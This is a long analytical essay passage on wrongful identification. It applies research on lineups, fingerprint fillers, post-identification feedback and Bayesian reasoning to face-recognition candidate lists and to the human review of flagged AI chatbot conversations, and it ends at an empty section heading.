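The researchers in these experiments could count errors because they knew which faces and fingerprints matched. Police with a real candidate list don't know this, and if they pick an innocent person, they can't tell that choice from a correct one until other evidence contradicts it. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking and robbery after facial recognition software put her mugshot on a candidate list and police judged that it matched the person on camera. Yuen (2024) notes in *Face Matching Lineups* that the mugshot was eight years old and that Woodruff was eight months pregnant, while the police report did not describe the robber as pregnant.

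Police lineups have a partial check on such errors. If a witness picks a filler, the police know that the witness is wrong, and the filler is not charged. According to estimates in Lab Manager, a trade magazine, witnesses pick a filler in 24% of lineups and reject everyone in 35%, which leaves 41% in which they pick the suspect. If witnesses chose in the same way from lineups made up entirely of suspects, the police would have an identification in 65% of cases and no sign that at least a third of those identifications were wrong.

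### One suspect or six

Suppose the culprit is absent from a lineup of six, and 60% of witnesses choose somebody at random.

| Outcome | One suspect, five fillers | Six suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks an innocent suspect | 10% | 60% |
| Witness picks a filler, a visible error | 50% | – |
| Witness picks nobody | 40% | 40% |

The witnesses behave the same way in both columns. With six suspects, six times as many witnesses incriminate an innocent person, and none of these errors is visible.

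The 10% figure holds only if the choices are random, which requires fillers who are as likely to be picked as the suspect. Colloff, Wade and Strange describe the case of Leonard Callace, whom a woman identified in 1986 as the man who had attacked her. She had described a man with a full beard, and Callace was the only one of the six men in the lineup who had one. The other five had only moustaches. Callace served six years before DNA evidence cleared him.

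Yuen measured how much this matters when people match faces rather than remember them. In her experiment, 541 students compared a still from a staged crime video with either one mugshot or six. When none of the six showed the person in the still, the students chose somebody 59% of the time, almost the same rate as in the example. Yuen hadn't designated any of the six as the suspect, so she estimated the risk to an innocent suspect under different assumptions.

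| Presentation | Innocent suspect chosen | Accuracy when a suspect was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Six suspects | 59% | 54% |
| One suspect, among the plausible choices | 23% | 74% |
| One suspect, no more tempting than any filler | 10% | 85% |
| Suspect alone | 20% | 82% |

The second row reflects how the students actually chose. Their choices clustered on about three of the six faces, although research assistants had picked all the fillers to resemble the culprit. If the innocent suspect is one of those three, he is no safer among the fillers than if his photograph were shown alone.

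### When more suspects are worth having

These comparisons assume that the culprit is equally likely to be in either kind of lineup, but replacing fillers with suspects can make it more likely that he is there. In 1986 Wells and Turtle took this into account, using Bayes' rule to calculate how likely the chosen person is to be guilty, given how likely the police thought it beforehand. The all-suspect lineup could produce stronger or weaker evidence against that person, depending on how much the extra suspects raised the chance that the culprit was present, but a witness was considerably more likely to pick an innocent suspect. Wells and Turtle also found that some police departments used all-suspect lineups, and that officers didn't always seem to appreciate the difference between the two kinds.

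Suppose that witnesses pick the culprit 60% of the time when he is in a six-person lineup and somebody else 15% of the time, and that 60% of witnesses pick someone at random when he is absent. If the lineup has only one suspect, with a 30% chance of being guilty, that chance rises to 72% when a witness picks him. A pick from an all-suspect lineup is as likely to be correct only if there is an 88% chance that one of the six is the culprit. Witnesses would then identify the culprit in 53% of all-suspect lineups, compared with 18% of single-suspect lineups, but they would pick an innocent suspect in about 20%, compared with 7%.

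A machine's candidate list resembles an all-suspect lineup because everyone on it is a possible match and nobody is known to be innocent. Most participants in Stewart and Kukucka's score task picked a presumably innocent man, and they could not have learned from the screen that they were wrong.

Wells and Turtle's argument is another reason to keep lists short. A longer list adds candidates from further down the ranking, and each is less likely to be the right one than those above it. In the FBI data, candidates below the top three accounted for less than 10% of identifications.

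Wells and Turtle recommended that police either mix suspects with fillers or first show the witness a lineup containing only fillers.

### Hiding the suspect's print

Fingerprint examiners often face the opposite situation, in which they compare the crime scene print with only one suspect's print. In 2013, Wells, Wilford and Smalarz proposed adding fillers here too. Under this filler-control method, the examiner sees the suspect's print among others that are known not to match, without knowing which is the suspect's. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) lists the benefits they expected. When an examiner chooses a filler, it reveals an error that would otherwise go unnoticed. Counting these errors gives an error rate in real cases for an examiner, a laboratory or a technique. Examiners who learn of their errors might also become less overconfident.

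Using fillers should also reduce contextual bias, such as the effect of hearing that the suspect has confessed. Quigley-McBride and Wells (2017), in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination*, argue that fillers remove this bias by disguising which sample is the suspect's. The examiner may still be too willing to choose a sample, but can't favor the suspect's. If the suspect's print is one of six that look equally plausible, only a sixth of the extra wrong choices will implicate him.

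Yuen reports that in a fingerprint test by Quigley-McBride and Wells (2018), fillers reduced false matches to the suspect's print and slightly reduced correct ones. People were no better at recognising that nothing matched, but many of their wrong choices now fell on fillers. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* (Quigley-McBride, 2020) describes a later replication with novices, which also found that fillers reduced the effect of suggestive information.

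The 2025 study shows in more detail what is lost. In its first experiment, 347 undergraduates watched a short training video and judged eight sets of prints, half of which contained a match. Some students saw only the suspect's print beside the crime scene print. Others saw it among three fillers and were notified whenever they picked a filler.

| Student's answer | Suspect's print alone | With three fillers |
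|---|---|---|
| *Suspect's print matches* | | |
| Picked the suspect | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Picked a filler | – | 40.8% |
| No match | 32.3% | 20.7% |
| *Suspect's print doesn't match* | | |
| Picked the suspect | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Picked a filler | – | 60.1% |
| No match | 64.3% | 26.7% |

Fillers cut false matches to the suspect by almost two-thirds and correct ones by over 40%. A match to the suspect was therefore correct about 74% of the time instead of 65%. In a second experiment, with 105 forensic science students, false matches fell from 29.9% to 9.7% and correct ones from 66.5% to 44.9%.

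In the first experiment, the fillers didn't appear to help students tell guilty suspects from innocent ones. If we count only whether a student picked the suspect, the formulas from the first section give a d′ of about 0.83 both with and without fillers, while the criterion rises from about 0 to 0.7 when fillers are added. Adding fillers therefore had the same effect on choices of the suspect as making the students stricter. A laboratory might get the same reduction in false matches, and lose as many correct ones, by telling examiners to demand more evidence, but it would then have no record of their errors.

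The record didn't improve the students' judgement of their own accuracy, either. In the first experiment, students with fillers overstated the accuracy of their matches by 28 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point for those without. Frequent messages about wrong choices didn't reduce the gap as the task went on. This is probably because fillers made the task harder, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard tasks. Trained examiners may react differently, and they can answer "inconclusive", which the students couldn't.

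### Finding fillers that an expert would take seriously

A practical objection is that good fillers are hard to find. In *Examining the Feasibility and Effectiveness of Fingerprint Lineups using Fingerprint Matching Techniques*, Huang wrote a program to choose them from a public database of about 1,900 prints. He sent five of the lineups to Heidi Eldridge, a forensic fingerprint analyst, who found them far too easy. In one, she rejected all four prints in nine seconds because their loops slanted the wrong way.

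Fillers can also be too similar to the crime scene print. Huang describes a 2020 study by Kukucka and colleagues that used a police fingerprint search system to find fillers for lineups. The fillers were so similar to the crime scene print that examiners made more false matches to them than correct matches to the true source. Huang thinks a larger database would help, but that researchers would also have to work out how similar fillers should be for experts.

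For faces, Yuen relays Wells's suggestion to find fillers by running the same search on a database from another region, whose residents were elsewhere when the crime took place. The advantage is that the suspect and the fillers would all be top results of a machine search. But the databases would need to be similar in size, because larger ones produce closer lookalikes, and someone would have to check that the fillers really were elsewhere.

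Fillers also add work, because somebody must assemble them and the examiner must compare more prints. Huang points out that many laboratories already have backlogs. One way to limit this work is to use fillers only when a second examiner verifies a match, which Quigley-McBride found also reduced incorrect matches. This approach suits candidate lists too, because there is no single suspect to hide until the first examiner has chosen one. The second examiner would then see the chosen candidate's print among fillers, without knowing which print it was.

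Fillers might have changed the second examiner's verdict in the Mayfield case, but only if they had resembled the Madrid print about as closely as Mayfield's did. Less similar fillers would have made Mayfield's print stand out.

Another way to save work is to use fewer fillers. Carlson and Carlson (2025), in *Eyewitness Identification*, report that witnesses were as accurate with three photographs as with six, nine or twelve. But a witness who chooses at random will pick an innocent suspect one time in three with two fillers, and one time in six with five. Their finding is also about memory, so it may not hold for examiners who have both prints in view.

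### The identifications that fillers cost

The loss of correct identifications is harder to answer. In Yuen's experiment, students recognised the culprit 83% of the time when they saw one photograph and 65% when they saw six. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how many of the suspects are guilty. Suppose police check 1,000 suspects, and the fillers are perfectly fair, so that false identifications fall from 20% to 10%.

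| Guilty suspects | Correct identifications lost | False identifications prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 90 |
| 500 | 90 | 50 |

Yuen argues that the first row is closer to reality when suspicion begins with a video, because the only evidence against the suspect may be a resemblance. This seems right to me when software has picked the suspect from a large database. But her argument supports using fillers only if they are fair. With the 23% estimate from her actual lineups, police would lose the same number of correct identifications and prevent no false ones.

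Fillers also weaken the evidence that a suspect is innocent. In the first fingerprint experiment, a "no match" judgment was correct 67% of the time without fillers and 56% of the time with them. Students who picked a filler or rejected every print did not judge the suspect's print separately.

Yuen tested a remedy, the rule-out procedure, in which people make their choice and then rate how sure they are that each remaining person is not the culprit. The extra ratings recovered much of the lost information. The area under the ROC curve, which measures discriminability from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), was 0.79 for ordinary lineups, 0.83 with the extra ratings and 0.85 for single photographs.

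Guyll and Madon have proposed a different design that doesn't make the real comparison harder. A go-between gives the examiner the real pair of prints and a mock pair whose answer is known, and the examiner judges each pair separately without knowing which is real. Errors on the mock pair are still visible, but the mock pair can't draw wrong choices away from an innocent suspect, so any protection would have to come from examiners taking more care. The 2025 paper describes the idea as promising but untested.

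### Files that show only the incriminating parts

"Suspect-only" can also describe the part of each item that a reviewer sees. A company might show its reviewers only the passages that made a classifier flag a conversation, without the context that could explain them. If a user asks about poisons in the fortieth message, a mention of a novel in the third message could explain why. Adding harmless conversations to the queue would not let reviewers see that earlier message.

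The closest experiments varied the information accompanying the evidence, with mixed results. Incriminating background increased false matches in Quigley-McBride and Wells's work, and a criminal record made accusations more likely in Stewart and Kukucka's. But Pena's *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience, and Stimulus Materials* found no effect on examiners' decisions from withholding case information or removing the irrelevant parts. None of these studies compared people who read a whole record with people who read only its worst passages.

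We can calculate how much an excerpt should count as evidence of guilt. Suppose that 1% of an innocent user's messages look suspicious out of context, compared with 10% of a guilty user's, and that whether one message looks suspicious is independent of the others. In a conversation of 200 messages, an innocent user has about a 60% chance of writing at least two suspicious ones, and a guilty user almost certainly will. If the software always shows two suspicious messages when it can find them, seeing two multiplies the odds of guilt by only about 1.7.

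If the software had instead picked two messages at random and both looked suspicious, the odds would rise a hundredfold. A reviewer who treats the excerpt as a fair sample of the conversation will greatly overestimate the strength of the evidence. A reviewer with the full record could see whether there were two suspicious messages or twenty, which separates these users almost perfectly.

A longer conversation is more likely to contain something that looks bad, just as a larger database is more likely to contain a lookalike.

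### Using fillers to measure errors in a misuse queue

In a misuse queue, a filler would be a conversation that careful reviewers have already read in full and confirmed to be harmless. The classifier should also have flagged it, because reviewers would easily recognize an ordinary chat about holiday plans as a filler. The company would mix fillers with new flags without telling the reviewer which were which.

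These fillers work differently from those in a lineup. The reviewer gives a separate verdict on each conversation, so a wrong verdict on a filler doesn't spare an innocent user. What the fillers provide is an estimate of the false-alarm rate:

F = fillers marked as misuse / all fillers reviewed.

Take the 5,090 flags from the first section, of which 90 were true, and the reviewer who condemned 581 users. The company knows only the totals, 5,090 and 581. Suppose it had added 500 fillers and the reviewer had marked 50 of them as misuse, giving an F of 10%. If *T* is the unknown number of true cases and *H* the unknown hit rate, then

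581 = *HT* + 0.10 × (5,090 − *T*).

The last term is the number of innocent users condemned, which is between 490 and 501 for any hit rate between 50% and 100%. The company can therefore estimate that about six in seven condemned users are innocent, without knowing whether any particular user is.

That estimate is less precise than it looks. With 500 fillers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 13%, so the innocent share could be anywhere from just under two-thirds to 100%. More fillers would narrow the range but would also take more of the reviewers' time.

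The calculation also assumes that fillers are as likely to fool the reviewer as other innocent flags. Conversations that were easy to verify as harmless may fool the reviewer less often, which would make the estimate too low. In the first fingerprint experiment, by contrast, the filler rate would have overstated the danger to an innocent suspect. When the suspect's print didn't match, students picked each filler about 20% of the time and the suspect only 13% of the time.

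Mistakes in verifying the fillers also distort the measured rate. If 2% of the supposed fillers were really misuse and the reviewer caught 90% of those, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 11.6%. The measured rate would be too low if reviewers could recognise fillers by their dates or format, or remembered them from an earlier week.

Fillers also make true cases rarer, which tends to make people stricter. In this example, the share of true cases falls only from 1.8% to 1.6%. But in a queue where 23% of flags are true, adding as many fillers as flags would halve that share, and the test itself might change how the reviewer behaves. Fillers can't measure how often reviewers miss true cases, because that would require conversations already verified as misuse.

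If reviewers normally see excerpts, the company should shorten the fillers by the same rule, so that the measured rate includes errors caused by missing context. It could then show the same fillers in full to other reviewers. Any difference between the two false-alarm rates would directly measure how often one-sided excerpts lead people to condemn innocent users.

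## Why can a reviewer become more confident than the evidence allows?

People who act on a reviewer's verdict often can't check it themselves, so they may rely on how sure the reviewer sounds. That makes sense if the reviewer's confidence comes only from the evidence. But experiments show that eyewitnesses can become more confident after their decision, without seeing the culprit again, because someone else seems to agree.

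Uriah Courtney's conviction, described earlier, relied on a witness whose confidence grew in this way. The National Academies report that the victim put her confidence at 60% when she first picked his photograph. At the trial she said she was sure and would never forget what he looked like. Her memory of the attacker can't have improved in the meantime. The officer who ran the lineup knew which man was the suspect and could have revealed this to her, and the prosecution told her the authorities believed she had picked the right man.

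### "Good, you identified the suspect"

In 1998 Wells and Bradfield tested how feedback on an identification affects eyewitnesses. They obtained 352 identifications from a lineup that didn't include the culprit, so every witness was wrong. They then randomly assigned witnesses to be told "Good, you identified the suspect", to be told that the suspect was a different member of the lineup, or to be told nothing. Finally, they asked all the witnesses how certain they had been when they chose, how good their view had been and how closely they had paid attention.

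These questions were about events before the feedback, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at that point. Yet witnesses who were told they were right remembered being much more certain than those who were told nothing. They also remembered having a better view and paying closer attention.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups* reports an experiment of this kind that Wells described in a 2017 talk. About 11% of witnesses who received no feedback said they had been positive or nearly positive about their choice, compared with 45% of those who were told they were right. Wells also mentioned a real case in which detectives clapped when the witness pointed to their suspect.

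The effect is one of the more reliable findings in eyewitness research. *The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (2014), by Steblay, Wells and Douglass, combines studies with about 7,000 participants from several countries. The slide set *Meta-Analyses of Estimator and System Variables* gives the effect's size for each question, in standard deviations.

| What witnesses were asked | Effect of confirming feedback |
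|---|---|
| How certain they had been | 0.98 |
| How willing they would be to testify | 0.98 |
| How good a basis they had for the choice | 0.90 |
| How easy the choice was | 0.86 |
| How good their view was | 0.58 |
| How closely they paid attention | 0.48 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.98 means that the average witness who received confirming feedback remembered being more certain than about 84% of those who received none. *Pre-feedback eyewitness statements* (Smalarz, 2015) reports from the meta-analysis that 29% of mistaken witnesses who received confirming feedback said they had been at least 80% confident, compared with 6% of those who received no feedback.

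In *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses*, Douglass and Steblay (2006) found that feedback had less effect on answers to more factual questions, such as how long the culprit was in view, and less effect when it told witnesses they were wrong. Wright and Skagerberg also found the effect outside the laboratory, in *Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses*. They questioned 134 witnesses to real crimes in Britain before and after the witnesses learned whether they had picked the suspect or a filler.

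### Why a remark can change what people remember

Wells and Bradfield argue that witnesses form little memory of how confident they felt or how good their view was. When asked, they work out an answer from what they now know. A witness who has apparently picked the right man concludes that she must have seen him well.

In support of this, they found in 1999 that the effect largely disappeared if witnesses first spent three minutes thinking privately about their confidence, view and attention, which gave them an earlier opinion to remember. Wells, Olson and Charman (2003), in *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, therefore expected that waiting 48 hours before giving feedback would weaken the effect, because witnesses would have had time to form an opinion by themselves. The delay made no difference among the 253 mistaken witnesses they tested. Perhaps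 people don't think about such things unless asked, or perhaps the explanation is incomplete.

The confirmation can come from someone other than an official. In 1994 Luus and Wells staged a theft in front of pairs of witnesses, separated them, and obtained 136 false identifications. They then gave the witnesses various accounts of what the other witness had supposedly done, and an interviewer posing as a police officer asked how confident they were.

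| What the witness heard about the other witness | Average confidence (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Chose the same person | 8.8 |
| Chose the same person, then withdrew the choice | 8.5 |
| Nothing | 6.9 |
| Chose someone else | 4.7 |
| Said the culprit wasn't in the lineup | 3.6 |

This experiment resembles a review team more closely than the others, because a colleague's agreement is a common form of feedback. The witnesses kept most of their added confidence after hearing that the other person had taken the choice back. If reviewers react the same way, they may keep the confidence they gained from a colleague's mistaken verdict even after it is corrected.

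It can be reasonable for a witness to become more confident on hearing that another witness chose the same man. If the other witness chose him independently, that is some evidence that he is guilty. But a court that asks a witness how sure she is wants to know how well the man matches her memory, and it will hear from the other witness separately. If her answer already includes the other witness's opinion, the court counts that opinion twice.

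Confirming feedback also makes mistaken witnesses harder to detect, because it raises their confidence more than that of accurate witnesses. In a 2014 experiment, Smalarz and Wells showed people videotaped testimony and asked them to judge whether each witness had identified the right person. When the witnesses had received no feedback, people believed 70% of the accurate ones and 36% of the mistaken ones. After confirming feedback, people believed about 63% of each group, so they could no longer tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

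### What confidence is worth at the first test

Researchers once doubted that an eyewitness's confidence was a good guide to accuracy, even when the witness had received no feedback. In 1995 Sporer and colleagues analysed 30 studies and found a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.41 for witnesses who chose someone from the lineup, and only 0.12 for those who chose no one.

Wixted and Wells (2017) took a more favourable view in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*. They conclude that a witness's confidence is a highly informative indicator of accuracy, but only at the first test and under what they call pristine conditions. The lineup must contain one suspect, who doesn't stand out. The officer must not know who the suspect is, must warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, and must record the witness's confidence immediately.

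Signal detection theory explains why it could be. The strength of the evidence determines both whether people say yes and how sure they feel. In the simplest model, with two equal hills, let *x* be the strength of the evidence, measured in standard deviations from the point midway between them. Evidence of strength *x* multiplies the odds of guilt by

e^(d′*x*).

For a witness with a d′ of 1.5, evidence one standard deviation above the midpoint multiplies the odds by about 4.5, and evidence two standard deviations above it multiplies them by about 20. A witness who is more confident because *x* is higher is therefore more likely to be right. An officer's congratulations raise the witness's stated confidence without changing *x*.

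A further problem with later tests is that the witness may recognise the suspect from the first lineup. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) quote earlier advice from Wixted and colleagues that jurors should consider a witness's certainty at the first identification and disregard certainty expressed at trial. In Courtney's case, jurors would have considered the witness's initial certainty of 60%.

Many real lineups don't meet the conditions, which limits the claim. Smalarz cites a 2013 survey of 1,377 American police agencies in which only 31% used officers who didn't know which person was the suspect. *Rethinking the Confident Eyewitness*, a reply to a related paper by Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, also questions how often real cases meet the conditions.

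A witness's confidence also doesn't reflect the base rate of guilt among suspects. A man whom a witness confidently picks is less likely to be guilty if the police found him by searching a large database than if they already had good reason to suspect him. The witness doesn't know how the police found him, so he or she would feel equally sure in both cases.

Recording a witness's first statement may not be enough to protect the people who rely on it. Smalarz recorded some witnesses' answers on video before they received feedback, and showed these recordings to some of the people judging their testimony. Neither recording the answers nor showing the recordings appeared to reduce the effect of feedback on those judgements. The result is hard to interpret because, unlike in the 2014 experiment, feedback didn't impair people's ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

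### A score that arrives before the verdict

An eyewitness usually gets feedback after choosing, but a reviewer often sees the machine's score first. That reviewer's confidence can't be recorded before the score has had a chance to affect it. Experiments described earlier showed that a machine's verdict can change people's answers. Mueller and colleagues tested how it affects their confidence, and whether a score has the same effect as a decision shown without one.

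Participants recruited in London judged 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of which showed two different people. They rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw a real face recognition system's output for that pair and rated it again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. Another group of 56 saw only the word "match" or "mismatch". Both groups knew that about a tenth of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been more than 99.9% accurate in earlier tests. The system made no errors on these pairs.

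The system's output improved discriminability by about the same amount in both groups. Both groups could have improved much more, because anyone who copied the system would have scored 100%, and nobody did.

To compare the changes in confidence, the researchers divided each change by the largest change possible. If *b* is the rating before seeing the output and *a* the rating after, the measure is

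(*a* − *b*) / (6 − *b*) when the rating goes up, and

(*a* − *b*) / (*b* − 1) when it goes down.

Someone who moves from 4 to 5 has used half of the room available, for a change of 0.5.

In the group that saw scores, pairs far above the threshold moved people's judgements strongly towards "same", pairs far below it moved them towards "different", and pairs near it moved them much less. The correlation between score and change in judgement was 0.68 for matching pairs and 0.63 for mismatched ones. In the group that saw only decisions, the correlations were −0.11 and 0.06, neither distinguishable from zero. A pair that had barely passed the threshold raised this group's confidence as much as one that had passed it easily.

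Mueller and colleagues describe the second group as relatively overconfident about the pairs on which the system was least certain. People were overconfident compared with the system's own certainty, but the system was right about those pairs too, so following it more closely there could only have helped. The warning is fair for systems that make mistakes, since the mistakes will tend to lie near the threshold. The two groups also took part in consecutive experiments, and the researchers didn't assign people to them at random.

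The group that saw only decisions was also more inclined to say "match", which made it more likely to miss a false identity. The researchers think this happened because nine out of ten decisions on the screen were "match". But the scores may instead have made the group that saw them more careful. A third group of 111 people judged the same pairs without any help from a machine. They did not differ significantly from the group that saw decisions, but they were more inclined to say "match" than the group that saw scores.

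On either reading, people had learned from the machine's output on earlier pairs, and this influenced how they rated a new pair before seeing its output for that pair. Asking reviewers to commit to a judgement before they see a score keeps that score from influencing the judgement, but it may not remove habits formed over hundreds of earlier scores.

People couldn't rely on a sense of their own accuracy to correct for this. Those who saw decisions also estimated how accurate they had been without help, and their estimates correlated only weakly with their real accuracy (0.34).

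There is very little direct evidence on whether scores inflate confidence in ranked lists. Mueller's participants judged one pair at a time. Dror and Wertheim's fingerprint examiners worked with real lists, but the researchers analysed only the examiners' conclusions and the time they took. In Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, people rated faces with higher scores as more similar, which isn't the same as being surer that one of them was the culprit. Heyer and colleagues found that people felt less confident with longer lists, but they tested length rather than scores.

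The closest finding may come from Wells, Rydell and Seelau, whose witnesses chose an innocent man more confidently when nobody else in the lineup fitted the description. Reviewers might likewise feel more confident about a candidate whose score is far above the rest, but that is a guess based on a memory experiment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer's confidence can be too high even when nobody congratulates them, if they treat their own agreement with the machine as new evidence.

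Suppose 1 in 100 conversations of a certain kind involves misuse, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 99. A classifier flags one of these conversations, and it is 20 times as likely to flag a conversation with misuse as one without. The odds rise to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%. A reviewer then reads the conversation and concludes that it is misuse. If the reviewer is five times as likely to conclude this about a flagged conversation with misuse as about a flagged one without, the odds rise to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

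Now suppose the reviewer saw the high score and went along with it. They would have said yes whether the user was guilty or innocent, so the verdict multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 17%. The file still contains a flag and a human confirmation, just as it would after an independent review, so anyone who takes the confirmation at face value will think the probability is 50%. If a supervisor then signs off by deferring to the reviewer, and a reader gives that signature a ratio of 5 as well, the reader will think the probability is 83% when it is still 17%.

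Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between independence and pure echo, but even occasional echoing makes a yes much weaker evidence. Suppose the independent reviewer says yes to 50% of guilty flagged conversations and 10% of innocent ones, which gives the ratio of 5. Another reviewer judges half of the flags just as well but automatically says yes to the rest. This reviewer says yes to 75% of the guilty conversations and 55% of the innocent ones. The ratio is now about 1.4, and a yes raises the probability of guilt from 17% to only about 22%. Reading half of the flags properly preserves much less than half of the review's value, because a considered yes looks the same as an automatic one.

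We can estimate the same ratio for the students in Fysh and Bindemann's study who were trying to check the computer's labels. When the label was "unresolved", they were about 2.4 times as likely to say "same" to a true match as to a mismatch. When the label was "same", they were only about 1.6 times as likely, so their "same" answers were weaker evidence of a true match when they agreed with the computer than when it gave no verdict.

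Two judgements can also overlap when the reviewer never sees the score, because the person and the machine may respond to the same features. To test for this, we have to look at matches and mismatches separately, since any two competent judges will agree that matches look more alike than mismatches. We need to know whether they find the same mismatches convincing. In the third experiment by Mueller and colleagues, the correlation between people's similarity ratings and the system's scores was 0.54 for matching pairs and 0.43 for mismatched pairs, although with only 16 mismatched pairs the second result wasn't statistically significant. People and the system evidently respond to some of the same features, so multiplying their ratios as if they were independent will overstate the evidence, though by less than if the reviewer had copied the score.

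### From a face search to an arrest

The wrongful arrest of Porcha Woodruff in Detroit, described in the previous section, began with a face search. The search listed her mugshot as a candidate because it resembled the camera image, and that resemblance was the only evidence the search could provide.

Next, police judged that the mugshot showed the person on camera. The search had already selected her because her mugshot looked like that person, so police could be expected to see a resemblance too, whether or not she was guilty. Their judgment may still have seemed like a second piece of evidence.

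The arrest then relied on that judgement, even though some of the available evidence had nothing to do with her face. She was pregnant, and the police report on the robber didn't mention a pregnancy. If a report would mention a robber's pregnancy four times out of five, the omission divides the odds of her guilt by five. That would cancel out a fully independent confirmation with a likelihood ratio of 5. If the confirmation only repeated the search result, the omission would leave the probability of her guilt lower than it was before anyone looked at the list.

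Police can then put the suspect's photograph in a lineup for a witness. The software picked the suspect for resembling the culprit, so the witness's choice is less independent than it looks, even though the witness saw the culprit and knows nothing about the software. The National Academies advise police to choose fillers who match the witness's description rather than the suspect's appearance. This is sensible in ordinary cases, but after a face search an innocent suspect may look much more like the culprit than fillers who share only his age, build and hair.

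In Wells's removal experiment, witnesses chose the culprit, when he was present, about 4 times as often as they chose the average innocent person when the culprit was absent, but only about 1.4 times as often as the innocent person they chose most often. A witness's choice of the suspect therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by about 4 if an innocent suspect would be no more tempting than the fillers, but by only about 1.4 if he would be the most tempting person in the lineup.

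The next table combines the steps, again starting from odds of 1 to 99 and a search result with a ratio of 20. The middle column treats each step as independent. The last column uses the lower ratios from Fysh and Bindemann's students and Wells's witnesses. Because these ratios come from different experiments, the totals are only illustrative.

| Step | Probability of guilt if steps are independent | Probability if each leans on the search |
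|---|---|---|
| Search returns the suspect | 17% | 17% |
| Analyst agrees (ratio 5 or 1.6) | 50% | 24% |
| Witness picks the suspect (ratio 4 or 1.4) | 80% | 31% |

On the lower figures, more than two in three people arrested on the basis of a software match, an analyst's confirmation and a witness's identification would be innocent. A detective who sees all three pieces of evidence could still reasonably think that the case is strong.

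Better fillers would help, but the software alone may not find them. Mueller and colleagues warn that fillers chosen this way can make a lineup unfair, because people and software don't agree closely about who looks alike. Six faces with equal scores may include one that a witness finds far more similar to the culprit than the rest.

If the officer then tells the witness that she picked the suspect, she becomes more confident in an identification that was already weaker evidence than it seemed. She may sincerely testify that she had a good view and was sure from the start. Learning later that the search result was unreliable might not lower her confidence much, since Luus and Wells's witnesses stayed almost as confident after the other witness's choice had been withdrawn.

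## How far do these findings apply to reviewing misuse of AI systems?

Most participants in the experiments described so far judged faces or fingerprints. Someone who reviews suspected misuse of a chatbot reads text, applies a company's rules to it and sometimes guesses what the user will do next. Whether these reviewers make the same errors depends partly on how companies organise the work, and outsiders can see only some of that.

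### From a flag to a ban or a call to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a review process for ChatGPT that starts with automated systems, which look for signs of rule-breaking in what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, reasoning models, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation, looking at the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, ban the user or escalate the case. Escalated cases get a deeper investigation, with structured criteria for the level of risk. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. Users can appeal against a ban.

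Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, lists warnings, suspensions and terminations among its possible sanctions. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, reports that since July 2026 Anthropic's consumer privacy policy has also let it pass data to the police on a "good faith belief", without a court order. The site relies on other people's reviews of the policy.

Some automated flags lead directly to a sanction, without a person reviewing them first. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that it may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.

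In the same announcement, OpenAI said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement, the most serious outcome, between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company didn't say how many led to arrests, which countries they went to, how many users they were drawn from, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027, but hasn't said which figures it will contain.

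Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Many such reports may need little human judgement. In the same period, Anthropic made 12,614 reports from hash matching, 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material, and 193 of other kinds, such as grooming. About 85% of its reports concerned files that somebody had already identified as illegal. The research on candidate lists matters more for the other 15%, and for threats of violence, where there is no list of known cases to match against.

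In its account of the process, OpenAI doesn't say whether reviewers see flags in ranked order or with a score, or how often they are wrong. It has designed at least one tool that shows reviewers a score, a classifier released in November 2026 that scores images for signs of child sexual abuse, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* reports. In early tests the classifier flagged 48% fewer images and still caught the same number of abusive ones. If an older system had produced 100 flags, 20 of them true, the new one would produce 52 flags with the same 20 among them, raising the share of true flags from 20% to 38%. The first users are outside organisations, so the release doesn't show what OpenAI's own reviewers see.

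The closest thing to an error rate is Anthropic's count of appeals. Banned users filed 35,000 appeals in the first half of 2025, and the company overturned about 1,000 bans, or 2.9%. In the second half, they filed 52,000 appeals and it overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3%. These rates don't show what share of all bans were wrong, because some innocent users never appeal, some guilty ones do, and whoever hears the appeal may defer to the original decision. The company would overturn 3.3% of appealed bans if 3.3% of the users who appealed were innocent and it corrected every error, or if 10% were innocent and it corrected a third of the errors.

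### The Tumbler Ridge account

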